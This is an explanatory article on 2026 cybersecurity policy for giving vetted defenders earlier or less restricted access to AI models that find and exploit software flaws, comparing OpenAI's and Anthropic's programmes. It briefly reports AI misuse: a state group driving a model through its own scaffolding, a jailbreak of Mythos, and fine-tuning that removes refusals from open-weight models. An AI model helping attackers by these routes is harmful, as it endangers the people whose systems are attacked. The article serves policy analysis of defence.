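# Giving trusted defenders first access to AI security tools: certification and selective deployment as cybersecurity policy

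## What it means to give defenders first access to AI security tools

Differential access is an approach to cybersecurity policy that shapes who can use an AI model's security abilities, so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. A defender is any person or organisation that protects computer systems, such as a software maker, a hospital's IT staff, or an independent researcher who looks for flaws. The approach usually gives trusted defenders, whom a company or government has vetted, earlier or less restricted access, while everyone else waits or gets a more limited tool. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), each began a programme of this kind, and the US government followed with an executive order.

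The reasoning behind it depends on what happens to a flaw in software between its discovery and its repair.

### From discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could abuse. An exploit is a working way to abuse it, and a patch is the change that repairs it.

Copy Fail, a vulnerability in Linux, went through all of this in the spring of 2026. Linux runs most of the world's servers, and the flaw was in its kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine. Anyone with an ordinary account on a computer could use it to take complete control. It had gone unnoticed since 2017, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security firm Theori, had the idea of where to look. According to Xint, Theori's AI platform, the firm's AI tool then scanned the kernel's entire cryptographic code in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious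 flaw it found.

According to UCLA's security notice *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), Theori reported the flaw to the Linux security team on 23 March, and the kernel's developers had a patch in their code by 1 April. Most users did not have the patch yet, because they get Linux through distributions, which are packaged versions of the system. Each distribution has to build the patch into its own package and send it out, and then somebody has to install it.

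On 29 April Theori announced the flaw and published a working exploit. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reports that the major distributions had already issued patches, but a critic of the disclosure says that none of the distributions in Theori's advisory had an update available at that moment. If the critic is right, users of those distributions faced a public exploit with no official update to install.

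Attackers quickly began exploiting Copy Fail. On 1 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerability Affecting Linux* (2026). CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 15 May to fix it, CyberInsider (2026) reported. Even these agencies therefore had until six weeks after the patch was available, and two weeks after CISA had confirmed attacks. The order does not bind a hospital or a small business. Attackers did need some foothold on the machine first, which a researcher at the security company Rapid7 described to CyberScoop as a large limiting factor.

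### Why the same help serves both sides

The search that found Copy Fail would have given a criminal the same result. It produced a description of where the flaw is and why it matters, which is equally useful for fixing the flaw and for exploiting it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a user could send in the same words before patching the code or before breaking into it.

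Defenders write exploits, as attackers do, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how bad it is. Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems for this reason.

Tests on Mozilla's Firefox browser give some idea of how an AI model's ability to find vulnerabilities compares with its ability to exploit them. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox over two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the same model the vulnerabilities it had found and asked it to write working exploits. It produced two after hundreds of attempts and about $4,000 in computing charges, InfoQ (2026) reported. At that point, the model was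 much better at finding vulnerabilities, which is what defenders need most, than at exploiting them.

That comfort lasted only until April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written many exploits without human steering. Examples in *Project Glasswing* (2026) include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. After the Firefox work, two Mozilla engineers had already suspected that widely used software contains a substantial backlog of such bugs.

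Once a model has found a flaw, a defender has to confirm it, write a patch and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. By 22 May, the partners in Anthropic's programme had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and Anthropic described checking, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck, which had previously been finding them. If everyone gets a new model on the same day, attackers can start exploiting the flaws it finds while defenders are still working through the queue. Differential access is meant to give defenders a head start, meaning the time between their getting a capability and attackers getting a similar one.

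A head start in finding software flaws helps defenders against only some attacks. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who in February 2026 used several commercial AI services to run a widespread attack with stolen login details, against devices with weak passwords and no second login check. Finding software flaws sooner would have done little for those victims, who needed better passwords.

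### What a company can control

Selective access requires a way to withhold access, and that depends on where the model runs.

When a company hosts a model, the model stays on computers the company controls. Users sign in, send requests over the internet and receive answers, but they don't receive the model itself. The account links each request to a customer, and the company can ask that customer for proof of identity or cut off their access. Safeguards are technical measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests for help stealing credentials, and runs separate automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious activity. A company that keeps logs can also look back and find a break-in carried out through many requests that each looked harmless.

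This control can be very blunt. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recounts how Anthropic suspended two of its models for every customer in June 2026, after a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from using them. The control also does not stop all misuse. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group had built its own scaffolding, the software that feeds a model tasks and acts on its output.

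A developer can't limit an open-weight model to trusted defenders, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training that make up the model) and run it on their own computer. The developer can't see users' requests, cut off their access, or recall the copies. A user with some skill can also remove the refusals the developer trained into the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples.

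A company can practise differential access with the models it hosts, but this becomes less valuable as open-weight models catch up. RUSI considers the public debate short-sighted on this point. It argues that some open-weight models now come close to the frontier on cybersecurity tests, although closed models keep an advantage in the hardest exploit work. The US government's voluntary testing framework may be short-sighted in the same way, because it covers only closed models, as Gao (2026) reported for a Chinese business news site in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

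### How differential access differs from its neighbours

One source for the term in its cybersecurity sense is *Asymmetry by Design*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. It defines the term as a strategy "to tilt the cybersecurity balance toward defense by shaping access" to powerful AI capabilities. The report's three approaches range from promoting wide use of low-risk capabilities, through managed access, to denying the riskiest ones to all but a select few. All three give priority to defenders, which distinguishes the strategy from restriction for its own sake.

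Two people could ask a hosted model to find the flaws in the same web server and write an exploit for the worst one. One might maintain the server's code, while the other might extort money from companies that run it.

A ban takes the tool away from both the extortionist and the maintainer, and the maintainer remains exposed to attack by anyone with a comparable model from another source.

If the same safeguards apply to all users, the maintainer and the extortionist get the same answer, because the filter checks the request and not who sent it. A strict filter blocks the maintainer's work, but the company can't relax it without giving the extortionist an exploit. OpenAI concedes that such restrictions have historically hindered good-faith work.

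Under differential access, the answer depends on who is asking. The maintainer applies, passes a check and gets the exploit, while the extortionist is refused, provided that the check works. A company can combine this with general safeguards. OpenAI, for example, keeps baseline protections for everyone and loosens some of them for users it has verified.

A staged public release is the easiest of these to confuse with differential access, since both make some people wait. The standard example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would hold back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and phishing. It released a version with 117 million parameters first and one with 345 million in May. The stages were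 meant to give people time to assess the models and discuss their effects on society. In November, OpenAI made the full model available for everyone to download.

In a staged release of this kind, access depends only on the date. Nobody has to qualify, and the last stage is open to all. But from May 2019 OpenAI also shared the larger versions of GPT-2 early with partners in the AI and security communities, which is closer to what today's programmes do. RUSI treats the access tiers of 2026 as a consolidation of that practice. GPT-2's partners studied the model, and their findings informed the decision to release it, but they could not make the public less vulnerable to fake news. Defenders with early access to a model that finds software flaws can fix some of the flaws before attackers look for them, so delaying wider release has a much more definite use.

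At the end of GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but admitted that it could not know of every threat. This is weak support for staging, because the model may have written too poorly to be worth abusing. OpenAI itself thought misuse would be more likely once such models became more reliable and coherent. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI published the weights anyway, partly because others could replicate the model without its help. OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model before its release, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling reproduced it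 in August, so holding the model back delayed access by only months, and by fewer than the official schedule suggests.

### Deciding who is trusted, and deciding who gets what

Differential access involves deciding who counts as a trusted defender and, separately, which tool each user gets. The first decision is certification, in which a company, a government or a third party checks that an applicant meets stated conditions and records the result in a form others can rely on. The second is selective deployment, which normally works through access tiers, levels of permission that determine which model a user can reach and which requests the model will answer.

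The most trusted defenders are not always the ones who need the most powerful tools. A hospital's IT department may be trustworthy but have no use for a model that writes exploits, or no staff who could handle one safely. An independent researcher may need that model but have no employer to vouch for them. Certification and deployment can also go wrong in different ways. A certifier may admit an impostor or reject a real defender who lacks the right paperwork. Even if certification works, an honest user may get a tool too weak to help, or one so powerful that it would be dangerous if a criminal got access with a stolen password.

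In OpenAI's programme, users first authenticate themselves as defenders, and customers in the highest tiers then receive GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI fine-tuned for security work. OpenAI says in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should grow with "trust, validation, and safeguards". Anthropic began with selective deployment. It chose its launch partners itself, mostly large technology companies, so it did not need a general test of who is trustworthy. By October 2026, it had opened three access tiers to applications from security teams, which requires such a test.

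### Timeline

- February to November 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the full model.
- May 2025: IAPS publishes *Asymmetry by Design*, with its framework for favouring defenders.
- 5 February 2026: OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosens restrictions for verified defenders.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview while the public goes without.
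- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and calls for a voluntary framework under which the government and developers would choose "trusted partners" for early access to the models most capable of hacking.
- 3 August 2026: A White House official confirms that the framework is finished but gives no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the administration later declines to release key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

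## The access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run

In December 2026 an independent security researcher could apply to both OpenAI and Anthropic for models that refuse less security work. Both companies would check the researcher's identity and offer only their lowest restricted tier, because they keep the higher tiers for organisations. The two programmes were much less alike at first. OpenAI started in February with an automated identity check for individuals, and Anthropic started in April with a list of organisations it had picked.

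### OpenAI starts with an identity check

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. Individuals could join by passing an automated identity check, and enterprises could request access for their teams. Members then got fewer refusals when OpenAI's filters flagged legitimate work as suspicious. Researchers who needed a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI prohibited all members from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests.

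OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for its models, intended for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April it named the first recipients: Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chain security, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which do vulnerability research.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers with access to GPT-5.4-Cyber (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). This model refuses less and can help a user work out what a compiled program does without its source code, as analysts often have to do with malware. OpenAI gave it first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The thousands of individuals mostly got the ordinary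 models with fewer interruptions.

OpenAI warned that it might restrict the permissive models where it can't see how people use them. One such case is zero data retention, under which the company keeps no copy of a customer's requests and answers. Another is access through a third party's platform, where OpenAI may not know who the user is or what the request is for.

Two days later OpenAI named seventeen organisations that had signed up. Eight were banks or asset managers. Five of the seventeen (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also among Anthropic's launch partners. In April 2026, companies of that size got access whether the AI developer favoured wide or narrow access.

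### What each tier will answer

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, published in May 2026, gives sample requests with the answers that users at different access levels would get. The first request is for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, GPT‑5.5 either stopped with a warning or offered safer help, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions. For a verified member, the same model wrote the exploit and a small vulnerable server to try it on.

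The next request was to run the exploit against a live website and execute a harmless command there. This time the model refused the verified member's request and offered defensive checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI was previewing with defenders of critical infrastructure, built the attack tool and tested it on a local server. So the middle level covered work that stopped short of attacking a live machine, and penetration testers, whose job includes such attacks, needed the top level.

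The preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5, but OpenAI had not meant it to be much more capable. On 22 June, the company released a full version with better hacking skills. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the full version scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. From then on, an impostor who got into the top tier would have access to a model that was more capable as well as more permissive.

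In August OpenAI reorganised its tiers under the name Daybreak, which it also uses for its whole suite of security products. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with fewer safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, which at that time meant GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the company's models on a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login check. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI picked these requests because they were advanced, so the figures don't measure how much Blue helps with its intended uses, malware analysis and incident response. But a penetration tester with only Blue access would have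 noticed almost no improvement over ordinary access on these advanced requests.

Even members of the top tier had reason to complain before August, because the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of the same requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models.

One of OpenAI's August examples shows how much now depends on the user's honesty. The request was for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Cookies can keep a person logged in to websites, so the tool would also be useful to a thief. GPT-5.6-Cyber wrote it, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. OpenAI's rules allow the tool only for authorised testing, but nothing in the request shows that the user is authorised.

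### Daybreak's terms at the end of 2026

An individual who applies for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, a small device that the user needs to sign in, and a setting that disables passwords and text-message codes. Someone who steals a member's password therefore can't use the account. Applicants complete an identity check after the security setup. Existing members had until 1 October to meet these requirements or lose access.

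OpenAI may reject an applicant who passes every check, because it also considers the intended use, the risk, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. For an enterprise, an administrator submits one application describing the organisation, its security capabilities and its planned work. OpenAI says no purchase or contract guarantees access.

What an approved user gets depends on the model:

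| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
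| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" on its own scale of hacking risk, so in August the company delayed its release. When the model came out in September, OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits and promised to allow Daybreak members more later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. By late November, the model refused fewer requests from Red members, and OpenAI had begun to extend this to Blue users, but only in organisations with Red approval.

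Individuals can't apply for Red, although OpenAI says a few may have it as an exception. In February, independent researchers who passed an identity check got fewer refusals on the company's most capable model for security work. Now the same check reduces refusals only on weaker models such as GPT-6 Sol. Those models may well be more useful than anything available in February, so independent researchers are probably worse off relative to large organisations but not in absolute terms.

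GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has the strictest admission requirements. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. An organisation needs Red approval, then a further approval for this model, and must send its requests from network addresses on an approved list.

In every tier, members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Under the enterprise contract, customers may not share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent, and OpenAI may suspend them at its sole discretion without a refund. If someone misuses a customer's credentials and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the customer must pay, without the usual limits on its liability. A bank can absorb that risk more easily than a five-person testing firm. Governments have a separate version, which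 allows defensive work for an approved government mission and forbids offensive operations.

OpenAI states on its application form that it does not expect these measures to stop all misuse. On its *Daybreak* page, it now advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders, a hundred times the sum it offered in February.

### Anthropic starts with a list

Anthropic announced eleven launch partners for Project Glasswing, none of which had to fill in a form to join. Nine were technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Apple, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and three sellers of network and security products, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All the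 participants could use Claude Mythos Preview to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and to carry out penetration tests.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits, which it expected to cover substantial use during the preview. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. (A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.) The company also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access through a separate scheme.

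In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to around 200. The expansion was meant to bring in more companies from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, since the first group had included few of them. Several of the new members were suppliers whose code many other organisations use. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

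NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic knew that Glasswing had reached far too few defenders. In the same announcement, it said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even at the low end of that estimate, 200,000, Glasswing had reached only one in a thousand.

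A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Anthropic said the two are the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos. Glasswing membership had previously given access to a model that nobody else could use, but from June it meant getting answers that the public version would refuse. Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported, well under half the price set for the preview.

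### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic had meanwhile set up a second route, the Cyber Verification Program, which was free and open to applications from anyone. It had a single tier, which reduced the safeguards on Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's models below Mythos, for professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards kept blocking. On 6 October the company expanded the programme to three tiers, all of which included Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, so security professionals have a strong reason to apply.

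The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers malware analysis, incident response and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government-issued photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details, describe their security work and attest to certain controls on their accounts. Anthropic aims to answer in two days. The rules of its *Cyber Verification Program* require applicants to have a paid plan and, from 15 December, to use a phishing-resistant sign-in method, meaning one whose credentials a fake login page can't capture.

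Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with permission, and it allows them to develop exploits. For this access, Anthropic asks for evidence it can check. A testing firm can show evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A smaller firm with none of these can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can provide a recent report or client reference. An in-house team must prove that its employer runs a real security programme and that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Applicants must also attest that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. An approved organisation can give this access to at most 75 people. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

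Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, aircraft operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. The limit is 25 people, and the applicant has to explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government and sets no target date. Anthropic considers Defense Access the right tier for most operators of critical infrastructure, and running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access and did not need new approval for the models that were current at the time.

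All three tiers prohibit the same activities, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Members must let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse, though customers who already had an exemption can keep that exemption for now. The normal retention period for Mythos models is 30 days.

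An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gives reasons the company might reject an organisation. One is being unable to confirm who the applicant is. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capability on or use it for something else. A contractor with an excellent security record could therefore still be rejected.

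The current model is Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists it at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price set for Mythos Preview in April. The model is therefore more affordable, but organisations must also pay for the controls that the higher tiers require, such as managed devices and background checks.

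### Reaching defenders who never apply

Many organisations will never apply to either programme. A small hospital or a town's water company typically buys its security from a supplier, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to reach these organisations by giving the supplier access.

OpenAI's partners, which include Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, can use Daybreak models in their products and services, including penetration tests for clients. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says that the partners' customers do not get access to the underlying model. Daybreak members outside the partner programme may use the models only for internal work.

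Anthropic has a similar rule and argues for it more fully. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the risk is greatest when a malicious user can steer the model directly. A customer who receives only a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit. In August the company therefore let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests repairs, without giving them direct access to the model. It also began working with security firms to build Mythos into their tools, and it put $35 million in credits into a fund for open-source security.

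The argument works well for patches but less well for lists of unfixed flaws, which an attacker could use as readily as the code's owner could. Claude Security returns detailed findings, so the risk of misuse depends heavily on whether each customer owns the code being scanned, as Anthropic says they do.

Anthropic now distinguishes between the kinds of service that security firms in its Cyber Verification Program offer. It accepts applications for managed services, in which the firm's own staff operate the model and send the client a finished report, and for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own instructions. Each service needs separate approval.

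### Where Google fits in

Google was a launch partner of Anthropic's Glasswing programme, and participants could use Mythos Preview through Google's cloud platform. Anthropic therefore treats Google as a trusted defender, but that does not establish whether Google vets defenders for special access to its own Gemini models. For this reason, this section compares only OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak | Anthropic: Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program since October 2026 |
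|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | By application; individuals can get Blue, Red is for organisations | Anthropic selected organisations, mainly for the importance of their software | By application; individuals can get Defense Access, higher tiers are for organisations |
| Size | In April 2026, OpenAI was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | About 50 organisations at first, about 200 from June | Up to 75 users per organisation in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access |
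| Model | General models in Blue; GPT-5.6 Cyber in Red; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet in every tier |
| Safeguards | Fewer refusals, depending on tier and model | Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted | Anthropic loosens cyber safeguards by tier |
| Oversight | OpenAI approves members, monitors use and can suspend them | Anthropic set security requirements and worked with the US government on the release of Mythos 5 | Anthropic monitors use; the US government helps review Specialized Access |

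### Why the companies chose differently

Anthropic justified the small group by saying in April that it could not release Mythos Preview widely until it got better at detecting and blocking the model's most dangerous outputs. In the meantime, it wanted to choose members that would each protect as many people as possible. The partners' systems make up a very large share of what attackers can target, so fifty organisations could do more good than their number suggests. Anthropic also had limited time, because it expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months of June, and some might release theirs without safeguards.

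OpenAI argued that the danger already existed because people were getting strong hacking abilities out of existing models by giving them better software and more computing time. It therefore saw little sense in making defenders wait for some future threshold. It also did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to use objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate. It believed its safeguards were good enough for broad release of the models it had in April, and expected versions of those safeguards to suffice for the more powerful models coming next.

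These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the companies were mostly talking about different products. OpenAI was defending wide access to models that still had safeguards. When it removed more of those safeguards in GPT-5.4-Cyber, it also gave access first to a small vetted group. Anthropic was restricting a model for which it did not yet have safeguards it trusted.

The disagreement was over how well safeguards can separate a defender's request from an attacker's. Anthropic said on 2 June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a Mythos-level model, and that making them precise as well was a major challenge. It still released Fable 5 to the public one week later, which was possible because it gave up on precision. Fable 5 blocked work that could help either attackers or defenders, so defenders have to apply for Mythos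 to do that work.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion. OpenAI released the model to the public with safeguards, as it had hoped in April, but only after a delay and with exploit creation blocked. It then reduced refusals for organisations in the Red tier first. OpenAI has thus become more selective as its models have improved, while Anthropic now lets individuals apply for access to its strongest model.

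OpenAI has spoken more about objective criteria, but Anthropic's criteria are more exact. Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access specify which documents count when a testing firm applies, while OpenAI's public factors include an applicant's ability to strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem, which is hard to measure. In both programmes the developer still makes the final decision. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as "a new power center in cybersecurity", since access to models now gives security companies an advantage that used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be better placed to run large projects of this kind, but as of December 2026 Anthropic still decides which security firms get access to Mythos.

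## Whether to restrict access at all

OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide to hold a model back before they could decide whom to let in. Holding a model back is certain to hinder some honest users and may or may not stop criminals, so the decision needs an argument of its own. The argument for differential access has five premises:

1. The model materially helps attackers, meaning that it lets them do much more than they can with the tools they already have.
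2. It also helps defenders.
3. Restricting it delays attackers.
4. Defenders use the delay to remove weaknesses.
5. The harm avoided exceeds the cost to the people left out.

The argument for restricting access holds only if all five conditions are met. An extremely dangerous model can still be a poor candidate for restriction, for example if criminals will have an equivalent next week.

### Help to attackers

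If a model adds little to what attackers can already do, restricting access to it prevents little harm and mostly hinders legitimate users.

In June 2026, a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic believed the government was alarmed by a jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If so, the directive may have been a mistake, because the suspension took away an ability that attackers could get elsewhere.

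Outsiders can't easily settle such a dispute because they can't test a model they aren't allowed to use. They also have reason to be suspicious. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* notes that AI companies' warnings about their own products can look like a strange form of marketing. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) support restriction but accept part of this objection. Their *Beyond Glasswing* lists reduced transparency among the drawbacks of managing access, and gives Anthropic's claims about Mythos as an example of what becomes hard to verify.

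A developer can answer the suspicion that it is restricting a model purely for marketing by letting independent testers try the model without releasing it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview and found that it could carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, with no active defenders on the network. This result makes it unlikely that the restriction is purely marketing, but everyone else still has to rely on the findings of a handful of testers.

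Riegler and colleagues raise a different difficulty, that the danger comes partly from the software around a model. They built a system around a very small model, with hand-written search patterns, a stock of known exploits and an automatic crash detector. It found all nine flaws they had planted in a test program. Without the hand-written parts, the same model confirmed none of them by crashing the program. An attacker with good software may therefore manage with a much weaker model than the one a company is withholding. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restricting a model is necessary but not sufficient.

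The case for restriction also depends on which attackers benefit. Joshua Saxe, who opposes restriction, points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes. He adds that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for years without transforming crime. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more worried about attackers below that level. Crime has been short of talent because most talented people don't want to be criminals, but he argues in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that AI could let attackers buy what they used to need skill for. On this view, the premise for restricting access can be true even if the best hackers gain almost nothing.

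### Help to defenders

If a dangerous model were useless to defenders, the developer would have no reason to give any of them access and could withhold the model entirely.

The best evidence that defenders benefit comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, by the economist Mosk (2026), which compared 13 large US organisations that had Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms that couldn't get it. The organisations with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, each adding about 36 a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier number. At the average firm with access, staff went from finding and publishing about 4 flaws a month themselves to 32, which suggests the firms weren't just passing on more reports from outsiders.

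The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Anthropic chose the firms with access, and the Chinese firms are smaller and work under different disclosure rules. The Chinese firms also had their own AI models, so Mosk estimates the benefit of having the restricted model rather than a weaker one, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to restrict access.

Saxe objects that attackers break into most organisations without using new flaws. They get in through administrator pages exposed to the internet, accounts with no second login check, old software with known flaws and staff accounts with far too many permissions. The attention and money that go to frontier models might do more good if spent on fixing these weaknesses.

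This is a good objection to treating restricted models as the main answer to cybercrime, but a weaker one to restricting them at all. Saxe wants defenders to use AI on exactly these problems, and finding accounts without a second login check hardly requires a model that writes exploits. A hospital could do much of this work with models that everyone can already use, so access to the strongest one would make little difference to it.

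The premise requires only that defenders gain something, not that AI favours defence overall. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and examined how AI might change each. Lohn concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer.

### Delay and the offensive overhang

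A restriction that doesn't slow attackers down at all is worse than no restriction, because it leaves most defenders without a tool that attackers have. Proponents of differential access call this danger an "offensive overhang", in which attackers use a capability that defenders lack and organisations become steadily more exposed.

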